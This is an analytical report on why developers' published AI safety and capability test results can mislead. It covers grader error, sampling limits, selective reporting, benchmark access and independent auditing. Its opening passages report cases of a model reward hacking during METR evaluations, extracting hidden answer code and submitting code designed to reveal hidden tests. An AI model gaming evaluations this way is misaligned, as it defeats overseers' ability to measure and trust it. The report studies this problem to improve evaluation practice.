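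METR looks for reward hacking before the final calculation. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. For GPT-5.4, the initial estimate of the time horizon was about 13 hours. After reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

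GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
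|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment involves an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed, which may understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut through a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on those runs as on comparable ones, and doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

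METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement, and its tasks do not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours (a working week), whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it would have depended on the developer's rule for handling cheating. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

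To check for reward hacking, evaluators need to read the transcripts, and they should set the rule for handling cheating before anyone sees the score. If a developer reports only the final score, outsiders cannot tell whether it checked. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for reward hacking in every assessment, and report which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a low rate in one harness may not carry over to another.

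### Grader error

Developers often use a language model as the grader because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Researchers usually check such a grader by having people label a sample of the same answers. The direction of the grader's errors varies from study to study.

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 234. It missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 harmless answers. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 out of all 270 answers. This rate is usually calculated as a share of actual violations. There were about 195 of these, judging by the other published figures, so the grader missed about 13% of them. Outside readers can find this slip only because the paper published its counts.

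*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that work with audio, found the opposite pattern. The grader missed 3 violations in 500 answers but wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones. In all 43, the model had clearly refused and then added something related but harmless, such as an explanation of the danger. A grader like this lowers a model's score for adding harmless material to a refusal, so a developer could raise the score by making refusals shorter.

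Graders seem to do much worse on answers produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that on average they performed only slightly better than chance on such data. An attack that makes many attempts can appear to succeed because of false alarms alone. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the attacker sends 100 variations of a request. Even if the model never gives a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that the grader will record at least one success, assuming its errors are independent. The paper found that Best-of-N, a popular attack of this kind, benefited disproportionately from false alarms. Requiring several flagged answers before counting a success made the evaluations more reliable.

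When nobody has labelled the answers, evaluators can still check whether a grader is consistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) examines whether graders give the same verdict after someone translates or paraphrases the text, and whether different graders agree. Inconsistency shows that some verdicts are wrong, but consistent graders may still share a mistake.

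If the grader's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Let p be the true share of answers that are violations and q the share that the grader flags. Let Se, the sensitivity, be the share of violations that it catches, and Sp, the specificity, the share of harmless answers that it passes. Flagged answers are either violations that the grader caught or harmless answers that it flagged by mistake:

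q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, adjusts a measured rate for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

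Small changes in Sp matter a lot when violations are rare. Suppose a developer promises a violation rate of at most 1%, and its grader, which catches 80% of violations, flags 100 of 10,000 answers (1%). The table compares a grader that never flags a harmless answer with one that wrongly flags 0.5% of them.

| | Sp = 100% | Sp = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the grader caught | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless answers it flagged by mistake | 0 | 50 |
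| Violations it missed | 25 | 13 |
| True violation rate | 1.25% | 0.63% |

The published figure is 1% in both cases, but the developer missed its target in one and met it by a wide margin in the other.

Current graders can have false-alarm rates well above 0.5%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The task was unrelated to safety, but a safety grader with the same error rates would report a violation rate of about 3% for a model that had committed none, so its raw count could never show that the true rate was below 1%.

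Whether a grader's errors raise or lower the reported rate also depends on the true rate of unsafe answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* describes its published attack success rates as lower bounds because its grader missed more violations than it falsely flagged. That comparison came from a sample where most answers were unsafe. If only 5% had been unsafe, a grader with the same error rates would have marked about 17% as unsafe.

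The correction becomes unstable when the grader is close to guessing. Se + Sp is then close to 1, so the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates of Se and Sp produce large changes in p. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and about reusing one model's calibration set for another. Reuse assumes that the grader makes the same errors on both models. The 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* suggest that a new model that explains its refusals at greater length could break that assumption.

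A developer can avoid the assumption by having people label a fresh random sample of each new model's answers. Suppose they find violations in 1.2% of the sample, while the grader flags 1.5% of the sample and 1% of the full set. The grader overestimated the violation rate in the sample by 0.3 percentage points, so a simple estimate for the full set is 1% − 0.3% = 0.7%. The sample has to be large, because a small one may contain hardly any violations.

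Official guidance supports checking automatic graders against human judgements but doesn't cover most safety tests. In January 2026, NIST released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on it in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, inspect test items by hand where possible and check the grader for bias. However, its guidance is mainly about capability tests and explicitly excludes red-teaming, refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave. The advice on graders would apply equally well to refusal rates, but the network doesn't ask developers to follow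 it when measuring them.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect grading, a test result is based on only a sample of what a model might write. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a larger margin of error because the test contains only some of those questions. Safety targets are nearly always about the wider population, since users will ask questions that the developer didn't test.

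Repeating the same questions does little to reduce this larger margin. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always fails gives no information about other tasks. Anthropic's influence-operations test, with ten conversations in each of 16 scenarios, has the same weakness. If the conversations within each scenario all turned out alike, the 160 results would give no more information about new scenarios than 16 would.

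NIST suggests using generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each question together. In its analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did. The method requires more assumptions, but it can identify questions that are unexpectedly hard and may be faulty.

When a test finds no failures at all, a simple calculation gives a limit on the true failure rate. If each trial has the same independent chance p of failure, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

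(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 500 trials, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. A developer that repeats a test and reports only the run with no failures can't claim these limits.

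The rule of three also applies to graders. To show that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless answers, people would need to check its verdicts on about 600 harmless answers and find no false alarms. A grader that misses violations may record no failures when some occurred. If it catches 80% of violations, the upper limit on the failure rate after 500 trials with no recorded failures rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

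A system can pass a published target without showing that its true violation rate meets it. A system with 11 violations on MLCommons' roughly 12,000 hidden prompts would earn the top grade, which requires a rate below 0.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 0.1%, the system could have no more than 6 violations, assuming the grader makes no mistakes.

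### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three fits ordinary use better than deliberate attack because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that trials don't affect one another. An attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so a safeguard that blocks 3,000 known jailbreaks could still fail against the first new one. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, and the failure rate for anyone who uses it may rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

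UK AISI's red team needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Even if thousands of attempts had failed in the first five hours, they would not have shown that the safeguards' failure rate was below 0.1%, because the attempts were steps in a single search rather than independent tests.

Developers can describe resistance to attack more accurately by stating how many attackers tried, how skilled they were, how much time and computing power they had, and what they could see of the safeguards. OpenAI recommends testing claims about expert misuse against the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. A target could then read "no team of three specialists finds a reusable jailbreak within 40 hours".

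Such a target still requires repeated trials, but each team's whole effort counts as one trial. If ten independent teams of similar skill all failed, the chance that the next such team would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This figure is the solution of (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, since the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials. To bring that limit below 1%, about 300 teams would have to fail.

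## What follows when the developer controls the data

A margin of error indicates how far chance might have moved a result from the truth only if the developer publishes whatever result its test produces. If the developer can run a test several times and choose which result to publish, the published figure can be misleading even when every transcript is genuine and every count is correct.

### How choosing a result changes the odds

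Suppose a developer promises a violation rate of at most 1%, but its model's true rate is 2%. In a test of 500 prompts, the model will commit 10 violations on average, and it will meet the target if it commits 5 or fewer. The chance of exactly k violations is C(500, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(500, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of 500. Adding up the chances for k = 0 to 5 gives 0.065, so the model has a 6.5% chance of wrongly passing.

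If the developer does ten independent runs, each with a 6.5% chance of passing, and publishes the best, the model fails only if all ten fail. Its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁰, or about 49%.

| Independent runs | Chance that the best one shows 1% or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 74% |

If the developer instead combined the ten runs into one result based on 5,000 answers, the chance of a rate of 1% or less would be below one in a million.

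This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer reuses the same 500 prompts and the model answers each one much the same way every time, the ten results will be nearly identical, and choosing among them will make little difference. The developer would get more variation by drawing new prompts or by changing the model snapshot, the system prompt or the grader.

A developer can bias the result without intending to deceive anyone. Its staff might investigate every failed run, find a plausible fault such as a broken tool, fix it and run the test again, but accept a pass without checking it. If they allow up to ten attempts, the model again has a 49% chance of passing.

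Stopping early has a similar effect. If the developer checks the running total after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as the violation rate is 1% or less, the chance of a pass within 500 prompts is about 46%. The first check alone has a 40% chance of a pass, which requires at most one violation in 100 prompts. There seems to be no documented case of a developer stopping a safety test early because the result looked good, but readers couldn't detect this from a system card that gives only the final number of prompts.

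### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some developers were testing several unreleased variants under anonymous names and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 including variants on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

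The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to test whether choosing among scores would help a developer. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is only noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

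The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena replied that the 100-point figure depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. The scores of the identical copies allow a rough check. Their margins of about 21 points either way imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten equally good variants would score about 16 points (1.5 standard errors) too high on average. A gain of 100 points would require real differences between the variants. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, which is true provided they release the model they picked.

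Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, while LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test privately and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

Singh and colleagues called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The leaderboard's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), includes neither. Developers can still test several variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw whichever they like. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

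If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now labels its score preliminary until enough users have voted on the released version. This removes most of the benefit of choosing a version that scored well by luck, because the developer made the choice before the new votes came in. Arena also refuses to stop testing a public model once it has started, and publishes the score, high or low. Developers could apply the first rule to safety tests by running the chosen model once more on new prompts and publishing that result.

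### Which model, and under what conditions

Meta's Llama 4 is also a documented case of a developer choosing a flattering version. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Arena now requires developers that list a model shortly before release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model.

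Two results can also differ for several reasons at once. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025, and that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems (180 rather than 290). Both figures may be accurate, but the December figure would have led readers to expect too much from the model that OpenAI eventually released.

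In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models explore and plan in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The higher score came from a harness that preserves more of the model's reasoning between requests.

OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much the model reasons before it answers. If the best setting differs between tests, no single setting will produce all the published scores. Reporting the maximum is cautious in a test of dangerous ability, but in a test of refusals or honesty it would overstate how well the model behaves at other settings. A safety target should therefore specify the setting most people use, or the one with the worst score.

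### Figures that change after publication

Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that several results had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the first copy, then 2%, and then 4.2% again by the following evening. If OpenAI had promised a rate of at most 3%, it would have missed the target, met it and missed it again within about 30 hours.

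Some of the other changes briefly made Astra look better against its rivals. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. But the model's score on a health benchmark rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model snapshot, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate for the available model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are common because these details are still changing just before a launch.

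The changes went in different directions, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely. But outsiders could not judge which hallucination rate was right. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy noted that the system card did not even give the number of test items.

Developers can also change the target instead of the figure, as Anthropic did when it reworded and later retired a roadmap goal.

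### When a developer pays for the test

A developer can influence a test that someone else wrote. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems, and its contract with Epoch AI let Epoch AI test any company's models and publish the results. But Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI could study most of the test while its competitors could not.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. After the criticism, Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough and promised to disclose funding and access in future. It defended the ownership terms as typical of commissioned work. It also said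 that the 50 held-out problems were not yet complete, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

OpenAI's access to the problems doesn't mean it trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two sets. By then Epoch AI was also withholding some of the Tier 4 problems, which are the hardest.

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
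|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were in the held-out set. These results give no sign that access helped, but they can't rule it out. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true advantage could be zero or as large as 25 points. If OpenAI had used FrontierMath scores to choose between training methods, its results might also have risen on both sets, which the comparison would not detect.

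OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI now states this alongside the results. Epoch AI also sells access to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, it commits to offering this access to every buyer on the same terms and never exclusively. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so no developer could have had an answer key at the time. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem.

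The secrecy clause is a documented case of a developer controlling what the public learned about a test, although the clause hid the funding rather than a bad result. There seems to be no documented case of a redaction that concealed a missed safety target, or of a developer avoiding a safety test because it expected to fail. Either would be very hard to document, since outsiders can't read what a developer removed or see a test it never ran.

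### Can self-controlled data show that a model met its target?

The argument against outsiders relying on a developer's data alone to establish that its model met a safety target is based on conflict of interest. The developer gains when the model meets the target, and it can influence the result in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Abdu and Jacobs add that developers' tests often seem authoritative because they resemble technical standards. Experts normally agree on a standard, and a recognised professional body approves it. A developer's safety test may look just as technical without going through any such process, so the company that sells the model decides what counts as safe.

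Good results help developers win customers and recruit engineers, but developers also publish unfavourable ones. Anthropic published the 86% for child safety next to the 99%, and OpenAI published GPT-5.5's poor result on conversations from real users. These results are credible because neither company had an obvious reason to invent them. They also show that developers care about more than good scores, perhaps because a reputation for candour is valuable. However, outsiders don't know how many bad results remain unpublished, so they couldn't distinguish a developer that disclosed three out of three from one that disclosed three out of thirty.

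Developers' expertise is the best reason to let them run tests. They know how to get the strongest performance from their models, and they have the computing power and access to variants without safeguards. An outsider with less knowledge, computing power and access might miss a dangerous ability. But the same knowledge makes it easier for developers to influence a result, because they also know which harnesses fail to bring out an ability.

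Legal liability limits some ways of influencing results more than others. Under California's SB 53, a developer would take a serious legal risk by inventing a result about catastrophic risk. But a developer that published the best of ten genuine runs might not have made a false statement, and if it had, it could plead good faith.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a developer's influence. They noticed the changes to Astra's figures, the customised Llama 4 and the gap in o3's scores, but in each case they had evidence that the developer didn't control: archived web pages, the leaderboard operator's knowledge of what it had ranked, or Epoch AI's own test. They would have nothing comparable for a private test of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

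Developers need to keep some test data private, such as weapons questions and working jailbreaks, but the reasons for that secrecy seldom apply to the number of prompts, the number of runs or the rule for when to stop testing.

The argument therefore holds for most private safety tests, although their results are still some evidence of safety. Compare a model whose true violation rate is 0.5% with one whose rate is 2%. In a single run of 500 prompts, the safer model has about a 96% chance of meeting a 1% target and the other has a 6.5% chance, so a pass is about 15 times as likely from the safer model. If the developer publishes the best of ten runs, the safer model almost always passes and the other passes 49% of the time, so a pass is only about twice as likely from the safer model. Outsiders who don't know the number of runs can't tell which of these ratios applies.

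### What a developer can do on its own

A developer can solve much of this problem by registering a test in advance. Before the run, it publishes the model version, the number of prompts, the grading method, the pass mark, the stopping rule and how it will treat broken or cheating runs. It then reports the result of that run, whatever it is. In the example above, the unsafe model's chance of passing would fall back from 49% to 6.5%.

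The developer can keep the prompts secret and publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file and doesn't reveal what is in it. A regulator that later sees the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer used the original prompts.

A dishonest developer could do ten runs and then register the best one as if it were new. Drawing the prompts at random from a large bank after registration would make this pointless, because luck in earlier runs wouldn't carry over. The developer could also register ten tests and report one, so it has to account for every registered test, including those it abandoned. Registration also makes legal liability more effective, because a developer that registered one run and secretly did ten would have to make a false statement to publish the best.

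Freezing a test's items, grader and settings keeps scores comparable from one release to the next. A developer could guard against contamination and training for the test by adding new items at each release and reporting scores on the frozen and new items separately.

When a test has to change, a version log lets readers follow the changes. Epoch AI's log for FrontierMath includes the date of the June 2026 corrections and the number of changes in each tier, and the old version is still available. In January, Epoch AI logged a fault in the grader, which meant it could regrade past answers without running the models again. A similar log for the Astra announcement would have given the date and reason for each change to the hallucination rate. Chen similarly told Fortune that companies should report what has changed about a test when they revise a score.

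Signed records protect the underlying data. The testing software time-stamps and digitally signs each transcript and verdict as soon as it creates them. It can also include in each record a hash of the previous one, so that deleting or editing a record breaks the chain. If the developer publishes the latest hash regularly, it can't later rebuild the whole chain undetected. The records would show that nobody had altered the results since the test, but not that the test was sound or that staff hadn't done other runs outside the system.

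Internal auditors could look for those other runs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that checks a company's risk controls and reports directly to its board, as is already standard in publicly listed firms. The head of the team proposes a plan of audits for the board to approve. The auditors might review the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls) or how the company makes decisions. To check a published violation rate, they could compare the number of reported runs with the company's computing records, read a random sample of transcripts and ask who decided to repeat a test.

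Reviewing only decisions is cheap but can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented security policies but had not patched known weaknesses that attackers exploited. Audits also go out of date. High-risk areas in other industries typically get a review once a year, while major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between reviews. Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits as a baseline, plus extra reviews in six to eight weeks when a new risk appears.

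In-house auditors can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and they know how its teams work. But a company with few technical experts to spare might ask them to audit controls that they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. They acknowledge that outsiders may regard internal auditing as "marking one's own homework", and favour combining an internal head of audit with external specialists. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board, but lets them choose who does the assessment.

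An internal audit can make it harder for staff to mislead the board. It gives outsiders less assurance, because the board also benefits when the company meets its targets, and the company can keep the auditors' findings private.

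## What makes an audit independent and deep enough

Hiring an auditor from outside the company may not be enough for people who want stronger assurance than an internal audit can give. "Audit" can mean several kinds of work, each of which settles only some doubts about a published figure. An outside auditor may also have reasons to be lenient if the company chooses and pays them.

### Four checks and the doubts they settle

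Suppose a developer promises a violation rate of at most 1% and reports 4 violations in 500 prompts, or 0.8%. An outsider could check the claim in four ways.

**Repeating the test** means running the same prompts through the same model in the same harness. If the developer reported 4 violations and the outsider finds 12, the developer was lucky, made a mistake or used settings it didn't describe. Finding 4 again shows that the figure is reproducible, but the repeat uses the same grader and the same faulty prompts as the original.

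**Running a new test** shows whether the developer's low rate of 0.8% extends beyond its own prompts. It can expose contamination or an easy set of prompts. But a rate of 3% on the new prompts wouldn't prove the 0.8% wrong, because the new prompts might be harder.

**Inspecting records and methods** means reading the transcripts, the grader's verdicts and the log of runs. This is the most direct way to find out whether a developer did ten runs and published only the best. It can also reveal grading errors. If 1% of the answers that the grader passed were really violations, an auditor who read 300 randomly chosen passes would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). However, the auditor could miss any runs that staff did not log.

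**Reviewing the developer's argument** means taking the numbers as given and checking whether they support the conclusion, so it can catch a bad inference but not a false number. For example, a reviewer might object that 500 single questions are weak evidence about long conversations, or that a safety margin is too thin.

Verification depends mainly on repeating the test and inspecting the records, while validation depends mainly on running new tests and reviewing the argument. A developer that advertises an "independent audit" after only one of the two leaves some doubts unresolved.

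### How much the auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a standard that combines several of these checks. Outsiders would use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm without being released, for example if someone steals it or staff use it carelessly.

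The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they assume about the developer's honesty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | They rely heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
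| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | They rely less on the company's statements | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | They take fewer assumptions for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

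An auditor checking the 0.8% figure at AAL-1 might receive a log showing a single run and have to assume that it was complete. The paper recommends deeper access for higher levels, which can include staff interviews and records of how the company allocated its computing power. The auditor could use that access to look for runs missing from the log, but only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the company had hidden any. So even if every leading developer reached the near-term goal, a sufficiently determined one could still deceive its auditor.

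Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend conducting periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, adding reviews after a release or a serious incident, and using continuous automated monitoring for the rest. Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when they no longer hold. For a violation rate, one such condition would be that the public still uses the model snapshot the auditor examined.

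The paper has contributors from organisations that assess AI systems, including Apollo Research and METR, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to be cautious about its recommendation to expand auditing, but it doesn't make distinguishing the levels less useful.

### Who selects, pays and can silence the auditor

An auditor needs access to make findings and independence to report them. An outsider can have one without the other. Gray Swan can publish whatever it finds with its own benchmark, but it sees only what a developer offers the public. A contractor working inside the company might see everything but need permission to publish any of it.

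Independence depends on who holds four powers:

- **Selection.** A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client, even if the current fee is fixed.
- **Dismissal.** A company can end an audit that is going badly, or threaten to.
- **Censorship.** A company with a veto over the report can publish only favourable findings.

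According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually give auditors access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the audit. SaferAI assessed 12 companies and found that none had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

The proposed remedies include disclosure of all financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for an auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Developers could still correct factual errors in the report and publish a redacted version, while their boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. It is reasonable to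 redact a working jailbreak, but the public version should still include any finding that the developer missed its target.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how these powers affect an auditor's honesty comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

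Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a full audit of a textile plant (the most common type in the study) cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

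The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 240 stayed under the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
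3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as backchecks, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

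Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
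| Particle readings that backchecks put at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations (a measure of spread) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system. The drop therefore wasn't due to better auditors.

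About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. Part of it came from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

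The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but mostly not enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. Honest reports changed behaviour where a bad reading was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator closed or disconnected plants, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

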